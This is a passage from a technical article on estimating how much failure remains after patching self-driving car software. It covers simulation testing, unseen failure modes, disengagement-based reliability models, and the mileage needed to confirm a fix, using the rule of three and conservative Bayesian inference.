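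They estimated about one failure per 10,000 runs, where a failure meant coming within 0.1 seconds of a collision. Each run covered about 200 meters, so the rate was one failure per 1,250 miles. Many openpilot cars also have radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time, so a real car might have avoided some of these crashes.

In some failures, low sun blinded the camera as openpilot was following another car. The perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about that car's position, but the planner gave the uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the car. A patch that retrained only the vision network might have made the blinding rarer but left the planner just as likely to crash whenever the network was uncertain for another reason.

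The largest gains in efficiency come from Feng, Sun and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous maneuver at selected moments. Almost every moment of highway driving is harmless, so they discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained only on the critical ones.

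In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 meters on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in normal traffic and in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs among the trained vehicles, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the results from the trained vehicles, including the shares of different crash types, agreed with those from normal traffic within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in normal traffic and about 91,000 with the trained vehicles.

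Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln sedan among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million runs on each track for plain sampling. Those totals don't include the simulated driving used to train the traffic for each track.

The traffic trained against one driving model also gave an accurate estimate for a second model without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling. A developer might therefore be able to reuse one test across software versions, which matters more for patches than the speed does. However, this result covers only two models, and a patch could still create failures in scenes that the trained traffic almost never produces.

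### How closely simulators match reality

Newer simulators are designed to produce more realistic images. Some rebuild a recorded street in 3D, as in the hidden-pedestrian experiments, but their images become unreliable away from the recorded route. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) instead presents a learned world model that generates the camera images. The model generates them from a map with boxes for the other road users, a text description of the weather and lighting, and its own recent images. Each time the policy acts, the simulator updates the map and the model generates the next images.

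With such a model, a developer could replay a failed summer scene in snow. But if the patched policy then failed, the cause could be the policy or an unrealistic image of snow. NVIDIA trained the model on about 21,000 hours of driving, with extra examples of rare weather and construction zones. Even so, the model has had the fewest examples of the situations a developer most needs to test.

The simulated collision rate also depends on how the surrounding traffic behaves. When NVIDIA compared two driving policies on its own dataset, the better one had collisions in 4.2% of cases and the other in 6.9%. Rear collisions accounted for 2.3 points of that 2.7-point difference. Whether a car gets hit from behind depends partly on whether the vehicle behind it can react. If the following traffic only repeats a recording, a patch that makes the car brake earlier will cause simulated crashes that a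 real driver would have avoided.

Researchers can measure the gap between simulation and reality more easily with robot arms, which fail often and do little harm. *DREAM* (2026) tested the same policies in a reconstructed scene and on a real robot, for two tasks. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator ranked the three types of policy correctly, but it underestimated how often they succeeded. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations over four tasks, but policies scored slightly higher in its learned simulator than in the real world. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator will underestimate a policy's success rate.

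The gap was larger in Dawson and colleagues' experiment with a one-tenth-scale car. Before the repair, the car failed in 4.4% of simulated trials but in five of 20 real ones (25%). If both sets of trials covered similar scenes, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The repair helped both in simulation and on the real car, but the simulation did not give an accurate failure rate.

Correct rankings are still weaker evidence for a patch than they seem, because the policies in *DREAM* differed in architecture or amount of training data, whereas two versions of a driving policy may differ only in a few situations per million miles. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the simulator should also reproduce how policies fail under each kind of change, such as a new layout or different visual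 conditions. A simulator could rank two driving policies correctly overall and still be wrong about which one handles glare better.

Developers can also use fleet recordings to check a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes replay error, which a developer measures by repeating a vehicle's recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the simulated path with the real one. A large error is a warning sign, but a small one shows only that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's motion. The images and the reactions of other drivers may still be unrealistic.

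### What the variations leave out

A simulation test covers only what the tester chose to vary. Feng and colleagues varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, which they suggest adding later. O'Kelly and colleagues varied the positions, angles, speeds and driving styles of six vehicles on one stretch of highway. Neither test could have revealed a failure caused by a police officer's hand signal, however many times it was run.

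The school-bus recurrence of January 2026 shows how easily a reasonable set of variations can miss the next failure. An obvious set for testing the November hotfix would have included different buses, approach speeds, traffic and stop-arm timings. The test could have included the remote assistant's wrong answer only if someone had thought to vary that answer too. This seems obvious after the incident, but the hotfix was meant to correct the software's priorities.

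In the earlier formula for what remains after a patch, a paired test can therefore estimate the unfixed share of the target mode, along with any related modes and regressions within the chosen variations. The estimate excludes failure modes outside every tested family.

### Where the weights come from

Importance sampling needs the operational profile, $P(x)$, to compute its weights. Plain sampling needs it too, because the developer has to draw scenes at their real frequencies. The aircraft results that Lee and colleagues cite show how much estimates depend on this profile. The US Federal Aviation Administration compared the existing collision-avoidance system with its replacement on three sets of simulated encounters.

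| Set of encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, existing system | Near collisions per 10,000, replacement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

The replacement's failure rate was more than 100 times as high in the third set as in the first, although the software was the same. The estimated improvement ranged from 17% to 54%. The replacement was better in every set, so its ranking was more reliable than its failure rate or the size of the improvement.

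In driving, the profile is often a rough approximation. O'Kelly and colleagues started all six vehicles within 40 meters of one another along the road, at 10 to 20 meters per second. Those conditions may suit a crowded freeway, but a failure rate measured in them would not apply to the same road at night. They note that their failure probability is meaningful only if the real distribution of traffic can be estimated. A search for failures depends less on that estimate, because a dangerous scene can be worth fixing even when its frequency is unknown.

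An error in the profile produces an error in the estimated failure rate. In the school-bus example, the estimate of one failure per 10,000 encounters assumed that a truck partly hides one bus in 1,000. If trucks hide one bus in 100 on the streets where the fleet drives, each of the 50 failures has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.002, and the estimate becomes one failure per 1,000. The developer can correct the estimate without rerunning the simulations, as long as the software hasn't changed, and can do the same when the fleet enters a new city. But the correction requires a count of how often trucks hide buses. If the fleet's records show only that the share is between one in 1,000 and one in 100, the estimate ranges from one failure per 10,000 encounters to one per 1,000, and more runs won't narrow that range.

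## How much failure is left in modes nobody has seen?

A developer can estimate how much failure remains in unseen modes by counting the failure modes that have occurred exactly once in its fleet. A fleet on the road also encounters situations that nobody thought to test, which a simulation does not. The estimate is rough for a learned policy because it depends heavily on how engineers sort failures into modes and leaves out regressions.

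ISO 21448, the safety standard for this kind of problem, requires developers to prove through statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is sufficiently low, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard sets no limits for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

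### From failures seen once to failures never seen

Suppose a policy has many failure modes, and mode $i$ causes failures at random, at an average of $r_i$ per mile. Let $T$ be the number of miles driven. (In the opening section, $r$ and $T$ had other meanings.) The probability that mode $i$ causes no failure in $T$ miles is $e^{-r_i T}$. If the developer then perfectly fixes every mode that has appeared, only the unseen ones remain, and their expected total rate is

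$$\sum_i r_i\, e^{-r_i T}.$$

The developer can't compute this sum directly because it knows neither the number of modes nor their rates, but it can estimate the sum by counting the modes seen exactly once. The probability that mode $i$ causes exactly one failure in $T$ miles is $r_i T e^{-r_i T}$. Summing this over all modes gives the expected number of modes seen exactly once, which is $T$ times the sum above. So if $S_1$ is the number of modes seen exactly once, $S_1/T$ equals the total rate of the unseen modes on average, whatever the individual rates are.

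This is the idea behind Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to machine learning by estimating the total probability of situations for which a system has too few examples, or none. The paper applies this to sensing devices rather than driving.

In an invented example, a fleet records 50 failures in 10 million miles, or five per million. Engineers sort them into 20 modes. Twelve modes caused one failure each, three caused two each, and the remaining five caused 32 between them. Based on the 12 modes seen only once, the estimated failure rate from unseen modes is 12 per 10 million miles, or 1.2 per million. Even if the developer fixed all 20 modes perfectly and introduced no regressions, about a quarter of the original failure rate would remain. At four million miles a week, the fleet would have about five failures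 a week from modes outside the original 20.

The standard error of this estimate is roughly $\sqrt{S_1 + 2S_2}\,/\,T$, where $S_2$ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. Here it is $\sqrt{18}$ per 10 million miles, or 0.42 per million, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.4 to 2.0 failures per million miles. That range accounts only for chance variation, and an unseen mode could be far more dangerous than any of the 20 on the list.

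The same mathematics gives the value of fixing an error that has happened once. One failure in 10 million miles suggests a rate of 0.1 per million, but the true rate is often lower. When there are many rare modes, a few of them will show up early by luck. The expected total rate of all modes seen once is $2S_2/T$, which in the example is 0.6 per million, or 0.05 for each of the 12. Fixing all 12 would therefore remove only about half as much failure as remains in the modes nobody has seen. (With only three modes seen twice, this figure is very uncertain.)

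### A worst-case limit

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), started from the same expression and asked how large it could possibly be. A mode that fails often has almost certainly appeared by now, and a mode that almost never fails adds very little. The worst mode lies in between. Differentiating $r e^{-rT}$ with respect to $r$ gives $(1 - rT)e^{-rT}$, which is zero when $r = 1/T$. At that rate the mode contributes $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, and no other rate gives more. For $N$ modes, the expected rate that remains is therefore at most

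$$\frac{N}{eT}.$$

With 100 modes and 10 million miles, the limit is 3.7 failures per million miles, or about one per 270,000 miles. Calculating it requires only $N$ and $T$, not failure records, but it falls slowly as the fleet drives more. The fleet would have to drive 3.7 billion miles to bring it down to one failure per 100 million miles, which would take nearly 18 years at four million miles a week.

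Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with failure records from conventional software. In one experiment, three versions of the same program contained 31 faults in total, and most of the times between failures were longer than the limit implied. In a telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the limit implied. Another program sometimes did worse than the limit, perhaps because people had begun to use or test it in new ways. Nobody knew the true number of faults in the telephone system or that last program, so Bishop and Bloomfield assumed it was 1.5 times the number found.

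The limit is usually pessimistic because a program reaches it only if every mode has a rate of exactly $1/T$. If the rates spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true figure is about a quarter of the limit. A later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a tighter limit from evidence that fault rates in software roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has established that the failure rates of a driving policy's modes also follow this distribution.

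### Where learned policies depart from the assumptions

Both calculations assume that a fix removes the whole mode. If each fix in the example prevented only 90% of its mode's failures, about 0.4 failures per million miles would remain from the 20 known modes, and the total would be 1.6 instead of 1.2. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for poor diagnosis by assuming that each fault must cause $d$ failures before engineers correct it, which multiplies their limit by $d$. Waymo's cars, for instance, entered closed freeway lanes again after each of three patches. If every mode took four failures to correct, the limit in the example would rise to one failure per 68,000 miles.

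Developers also start patching before they reach 10 million miles. When they fix a mode after its first failure, it can't appear a second time, so it stays in the "seen once" group and makes $S_1/T$ too high. A simple alternative is to count how many new modes have appeared recently. If seven appeared in the last five million miles, the unseen modes together cause about 1.4 failures per million miles. This estimate is slightly high because new modes appear less often toward the end of that stretch.

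Regressions are harder to allow for, because neither $S_1$ nor the recent count of new modes includes errors that next week's release will introduce. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that regressions matter little in the long run, because the same limit applies to a new fault, with the miles counted from the day the correction went in. But after one day at four million miles a week, a single regression could contribute up to 0.64 failures per million miles, 17 times the limit for a mode that has stayed hidden for 10 million miles. In the 31-fault experiment, the one failure that came far earlier than their limit allowed was due to a fault that a correction had introduced.

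Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do. Retraining also breaks the assumption that a fix leaves the failure rates of all other modes unchanged. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes in the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update potentially invalidates the experience before it. If a retrained policy is different enough, $T$ goes back to zero for every mode.

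The operational profile must also stay the same. An estimate from 10 million miles of summer driving could be much too low for September, when school buses return. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump each time a system enters a new kind of use. They expect their limit to hold again only after usage has covered every kind several times. A robotaxi company that keeps adding cities, freeways and colder weather may not reach that point for years.

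A developer can detect such changes from its own records. If the first five million miles contain nine modes seen once, the next five million should contain about nine failures in modes absent from the first, provided the software has not changed. If there are 25, the driving conditions have probably changed. A developer can also keep separate counts for freeways, city streets and school zones and weight them by how often the fleet will drive in each, although each count will be smaller and less certain. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* works out a related correction for protection systems tested on a different mix of demands from the one they meet in use.

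The worst-case limit also needs a value for $N$. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in conventional software from the amount of code, but a trained network has no lines of code to count, and its number of weights is not a useful guide to its number of failure modes. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A method that Anne Chao published in 1984 estimates that the number of unseen species, or here unseen modes, is at least $S_1^2/(2S_2)$. In the example that is $144/6 = 24$, so the policy probably has at least 44 modes. This is a lower bound on $N$, but the worst-case formula needs an upper bound. If $N$ is effectively infinite, with each mode infinitely rare, finding and fixing failures does not reduce the failure rate at all, as Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge. The Good–Turing estimate does not require a finite $N$.

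### How sorting changes the estimate

We have assumed so far that engineers agree on what counts as one mode. Suppose three teams sort the same 50 failures by different rules.

| Sorting rule | Modes | Modes seen once | Estimated rate of unseen modes, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outcome, such as "hit a stationary object" | 6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Suspected cause | 20 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Every distinct scene | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |

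One estimate is 50 times another, even though the records are identical, because each correctly answers a different question. The first team estimates how often the fleet will fail with an outcome it has never had before, which is rarely what a developer needs to know. The third team assumes that fixing a failure in one scene doesn't help in any other scene, and under that assumption no fix reduces the failure rate.

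For a patch, failures should be grouped into modes that one fix removes together. A developer can't know these groups in advance because they depend on how far a correction generalizes, which varied with the policy and the training method in the retraining experiments. The school-bus incident of January 2026 belonged to a mode Waymo already knew about if failures are grouped by visible outcome, but it was the first in a new mode if they are grouped by cause.

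Merging modes can lower $S_1$ but never raise it. Broad categories can therefore make the remaining failures look fewer, and a company that wants to show progress has an incentive to use them. The estimate would be more convincing if the developer chose the sorting rule before looking at the failures. The developer could then check the rule with a held-out test on failures from the same mode.

### Rare faults and heavy tails

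Unseen modes matter most when a large share of failure comes from modes that are each very rare. Conventional software has many such modes. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. About a third of the faults in those systems each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A car averaging 25 mph would drive over a billion miles in that time.

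One such fault hardly matters. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes comes from a fairly small number of frequent faults that users find early. Later fixes bring less benefit. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control program that engineers corrected after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

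If there are enough very rare faults, though, together they can cause more failures than all the others. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary systems that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles, but with 100 kinds of surprise in one and 100,000 in the other. The table applies the formulas above to this example, assuming a billion miles of testing and perfect fixes.

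| | 100 modes | 100,000 modes |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failures in one mode | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Failures expected in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Modes seen at least once | Practically all | About 1,000 |
| Modes seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
| Failure rate after all the fixes | Almost zero | One per 1.01 million miles |
| Worst-case limit, $N/(eT)$ | One per 27 million miles | One per 27,000 miles |

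In the system with 100,000 modes, the developer would make about 1,000 successful fixes and reduce the failure rate by 1%. The worst-case limit is useless there, because it is far above the failure rate the system started with. But the developer could detect the problem by counting the modes seen once, since nearly every failure would be the first of its kind. This count would distinguish the two systems long before a billion miles. After 200 million miles, each would have had about 200 failures. About 27 modes would have appeared exactly once in the system with 100 modes, while almost all 200 failures would come from different modes in the system with 100,000.

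Koopman calls such a distribution heavy-tailed, and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he conjectured that it could make acceptable safety impossible to reach by driving, failing and fixing alone. He is more confident in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), where he calls the number of edge cases practically infinite. Many of them are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian leaning on the pole of a stop sign looks similar to a construction worker holding a stop sign, but the car should stop and then drive on in the first case and stay stopped in the second.

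No real tail goes on forever. A reply to the online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes this point about an insurance company, whose largest possible payout is finite. This doesn't help much here, because the system with 100,000 modes also has a finite tail, and a fleet driving four million miles a week would need about 480 years to cover 100 billion miles.

A better objection is that each fix may remove more than one mode. Koopman's example assumes that every surprise needs its own fix, but retraining often corrects similar errors too. If each of the 1,000 fixes also removed nine unseen modes, the failure rate would fall by about 10% instead of 1%. To halve it, each fix would have to remove about 50 modes in total. No experiment described so far counts how many modes a fix removes, and Koopman doubts that retraining reliably corrects even the error it was meant for.

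Companies can also reduce the harm from unseen modes without finding them first. Koopman notes that robotaxi companies already do this with remote assistants, who supply the common sense that the software lacks. This works only if the assistant answers correctly and the car detects that it needs help, but learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) recommends that developers monitor and investigate near misses as well as crashes. If near misses are much more common than crashes and have the same causes, they reveal failure modes sooner because they provide more events over the same number of miles. But a mode that causes a crash with no near misses first would stay hidden for just as long.

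### Extrapolating from disengagements

A developer can also fit a curve, known as a reliability-growth model, to the whole history of failures and extend it, without sorting the failures into modes. The developer assumes that each failure leads to a correction, so the gaps between failures tend to get longer, and uses the past gaps to predict the next one. For self-driving cars, researchers have mostly applied these models to disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report disengagements to the state.

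Zhao and colleagues did this with Waymo's reports in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The data covered 528 disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, eight models predicted the median distance to the next. Most of the models consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated this distance. Adjusting each model for its past errors removed much of this bias, and the best estimate of the median distance at the end of the period was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The reports gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues had to place the disengagements at random within each month.

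Others have modeled individual cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) multiplies each car's daily mileage by a baseline rate that changes over time. The data came from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox, according to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The study found that reliability grew for some of them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) returns to the California records with a simpler model that estimates the monthly percentage change in each company's disengagements per mile. The paper warns that a disengagement is not a crash, and its monthly totals hide differences between cars.

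None of these models separates old modes from new ones. A falling rate could mean that engineers have removed a few frequent problems while failures from unseen modes are as common as before. In the earlier example, fixing the 20 known modes would cut the rate from 5 failures per million miles to 1.2. A model that extrapolated from that drop would predict further rapid improvement, even though all the remaining failures would be in modes the developer had not yet found.

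Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the models are useful for planning tests but warned against using them to judge safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes miss a dangerous situation that ends well by luck. As the software improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall faster than dangerous errors. A company that wants a better record also has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

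Their other objection would apply even to perfect records. The failure rate can fall over many updates even if some of them made the policy worse, and the version on the road is always the latest one. If the latest update made the policy much worse, a model would still predict a long distance to the next failure until that failure happened.

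## How much driving without a recurrence shows that a fix worked?

Miles driven since the patch are the most direct evidence about the version now on the road. To show with 95% confidence that an error is now rarer than a target rate, a fleet must drive without a recurrence for about three times the average distance between errors at that rate. If the error happened twice in 10 million miles before the patch, its estimated rate was one per 5 million miles. The fleet would then need about 15 million miles to show that the rate is below that estimate, and 150 million to show a tenfold fall. Counting miles from before the patch can reduce these distances, but only if the developer can justify an assumption about how the two versions compare.

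### The rule of three

Suppose the patched policy repeats the error with probability $p$ in each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of no recurrence in $n$ miles is then $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives $pn = \ln 20$, or almost exactly 3. So after $n$ miles without a recurrence, the 95% upper bound is

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

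If the true rate were higher than this bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the fix worked also depends on how likely it was to work in the first place, so it is not necessarily 95%.

Two failures in 10 million miles give an estimated rate of 0.2 per million miles. If the failure does not recur after the fix, the upper bound on its rate falls to 0.2 per million miles after 15 million miles and to 0.02 after 150 million. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need just under four weeks to cover 15 million miles and nearly nine months to cover 150 million.

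All these miles have to come from the same software in comparable conditions. If the developer releases a new version every two weeks, each version drives only eight million miles, and the bound never gets below 0.375 per million, nearly twice the old estimate.

A patch may have helped even if the error recurs once. With one failure, the bound is about $4.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, so the fleet would need 24 million miles instead of 15 million to bring the bound below the old estimate. A clean record can also mislead a developer who checks many patches, because on average one in 20 patches that did nothing would pass a 5% test.

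### Uncertainty about the old rate

The 15-million-mile figure is based on an old rate of exactly 0.2 failures per million miles, but two failures are weak evidence for any particular rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.7 per million. At the low end of that range, an unpatched error would have about a 70% chance of not recurring in 15 million miles.

A direct comparison of the two periods allows for this uncertainty. If the patch did nothing, each of the $k$ failures could equally well have happened anywhere in the old and new miles combined. The probability that all of them happened before the patch is then

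$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}\right)^{k}.$$

The table shows how far the fleet must drive without a recurrence before this probability falls to 5%. It compares that distance with the result of the rule of three.

| Failures in 10 million miles before the patch | Miles needed if the old rate is exact | Miles needed if the old rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 190 million |
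| 2 | 15 million | 35 million |
| 5 | 6 million | 8.2 million |
| 10 | 3 million | 3.5 million |

Driving without a recurrence can therefore confirm a fix fairly quickly if the error was frequent, but hardly ever if it had happened only once. Even 190 million miles may be too few if the error was one of many rare ones and happened early by chance.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

For errors that can happen only in rare situations, encounters are a better unit than miles. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and failed twice in 10 million miles before the patch. That is two failures in 1,000 encounters, or 0.2%. After the patch, the fleet needs 1,500 encounters without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 0.2%. That would take 15 million miles in ordinary school weeks, but the same mileage over the summer might include only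 100 encounters. The upper bound would then be 3% per encounter, or 15 times the old estimate.

A developer can also collect encounters on purpose. If 100 cars drive routes where each meets three stopped buses a day, they reach 1,500 encounters in five school days. Those buses should be typical of those the fleet normally meets, including some on side streets and some partly hidden by other vehicles. In a city with twice as many school buses, the bound per mile could double even if the bound per encounter stayed the same.

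Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use an even smaller unit, the single decision. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. They count its decisions within one "operational slice", such as dry daytime driving at signalized intersections in one speed range with one software version.

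Counting individual decisions instead of encounters gives a larger number but not necessarily more evidence. A car makes many decisions while it waits behind one bus, and if it has recognized the stop arm once, it will probably recognize it again a moment later. Counting 100 decisions per encounter would turn 1,500 encounters into 150,000 successes without testing the patch on any more buses.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was correct. Salako and Muhammad point out that if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Similarly, if a truck blocks a car from passing a school bus, the fact that the car stays behind the bus doesn't show that the patch works.

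### When successes come in runs

The rule of three assumes that miles or encounters are independent, but driving conditions often persist from one to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine this problem with a model whose two parameters are the overall probability of failure, $x$, and the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If the second parameter is 100%, the system either fails every test in a run or passes them all, so a clean run of any length has probability $1-x$. A system that fails 1% of the time would then have a 99% chance of a clean run, whether the run has 10 tests or 10 million.

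Real driving lies somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Salako and Zhao found that ignoring possible dependence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who begins with too little confidence in a system can eventually lose confidence as it keeps succeeding, because a very long clean run starts to look like a long stretch of easy conditions.

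A fleet can reduce this problem by varying its exposure, for instance by passing buses on many streets instead of repeatedly at one stop.

### Testing that continues after a failure

A related problem arises when software fails during a planned test. Safety-critical projects commonly require engineers to remove every known fault, so they fix the software and resume testing. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives rules for how much testing should follow the fix. It covers software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

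Before any test, their calculation treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ demands without a failure, the probability that the next $m$ demands will also succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 4,602 demands without a failure, the software has a 99% chance of handling another 46. If it fails during the test and engineers fix it, the more cautious approach is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. Engineers may think it cautious to discard the earlier results and start again from zero, but Littlewood and Wright showed that this is less cautious, as recounted in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). With the more cautious method, the required total rises to 9,229 demands with one failure and 13,855 with two.

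If the software fails on the first demand, this rule requires 9,228 more, whereas a fresh start requires 4,602. If it fails on demand 4,600, the rule requires 4,629 more, almost the same as a fresh start. A fresh start therefore never requires more demands than the rule, and it requires far fewer when the failure comes early. The rule allows for the possibility that the fix didn't help, but not that it made the software worse, in which case even the larger total is too small.

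### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Wright start by assuming that a safety system is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 0.1% of the time, which nobody really believes. This assumption is a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing begins. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify all of it.

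Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the parts of the prior that an assessor can defend. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a four-step calculation about deaths caused by a self-driving car.

1. The assessor chooses a claim. Here it is that the rate of fatal events per mile is at most $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, the rate for American human drivers in 2013.
2. The assessor states a belief. Here it is a confidence of $\theta = 90\%$ that the car already meets a much stricter engineering goal, $\varepsilon = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$, or 100 times safer than human drivers.
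3. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test.
4. The assessor updates this worst prior with the miles driven.

Zhao and colleagues prove what the worst prior looks like. When no deaths have occurred, it has only two points, with probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$ and probability $1-\theta$ just above $p$. This places the good cars as close to bad as the belief allows and the bad cars as close to good as possible, so clean miles do the least to tell them apart. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is at least

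$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Reaching a confidence of $c$ therefore takes about

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

miles. For 95% confidence, this comes to 69 million. The rule of three gives 275 million, which is also the figure in a widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the engineering goal, CBI requires 476 million miles.

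Most of the assessor's confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the prior belief. The assessor was already 90% confident before the car drove a mile, and the driving raised that to 95%. Because of the same prior belief, no clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$.

The formula also applies to the error that happened twice in 10 million miles. Suppose the developer wants to show that its rate is now below 0.2 per million miles. If simulation and held-out tests justify 80% confidence that the patch cut the rate to 0.02 per million or less, the developer needs about 8.7 million clean miles, instead of 15 million under the rule of three. With 50% confidence, it needs 16.4 million, slightly more than under that rule.

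Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on the share of similar past systems, with similar evidence, that turned out to be as good as expected. For patches, that would be the share of comparable fixes that held. A developer would have to calculate this from its own complete list of patches, including those that failed.

The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound on the failure rate differs from the one that gives the highest average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer the other gives a result that is too optimistic.

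### What one failure does to the calculation

Under CBI, a single failure can greatly increase the mileage needed to support a claim. If one death occurs in Zhao and colleagues' example, their theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles in total for the same claim, more than 20 times the original 69 million. After the death, the worst prior is one in which a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

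Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared CBI with Littlewood and Wright's calculation for the same claim about 46 future demands. They kept only the original prior's probabilities that the chance of failure was below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000.

| Failures during the test | Demands needed with the full prior | Demands needed with CBI |
|---|---|---|
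| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

CBI requires about 10 times as many demands as the shorter test when there are no failures, and more than five times as many when there are one or two. Much of the shorter test's strength therefore came from details of the prior that an assessor might not be able to justify. With some weaker prior beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

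The type of failure can also affect how much evidence is needed. The safety monitor in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper can fail by intervening when it should not or by failing to intervene when it should. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference until the record contains a failure. In one case, after a single failure, an analysis that took the type into account required about 1,000 times as many further successes as one that ignored it.

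In another case, no number was enough, because the assessor had not ruled out that an acceptable monitor never makes one of the two errors. If the monitor then makes that error, it is certain to be unacceptable under the worst prior.

A developer that records a recurrence only as "passed a school bus", without its cause, loses the same kind of information.

### Carrying miles over from the old version

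So far, all the clean miles have had to come from driving after the patch. Developers often have far more miles from before it, which they can treat in two simple ways. They can restart the count, because the patched system is new and nobody has measured its failures, or they can keep the old miles, because the vehicle, the roads and most of the software are unchanged.

A developer that restarts its mileage count after every release may never collect enough miles to show anything about rare accidents, while one that keeps all its earlier miles would go on claiming the old safety record even after a disastrous update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, reject both approaches as all-or-nothing.

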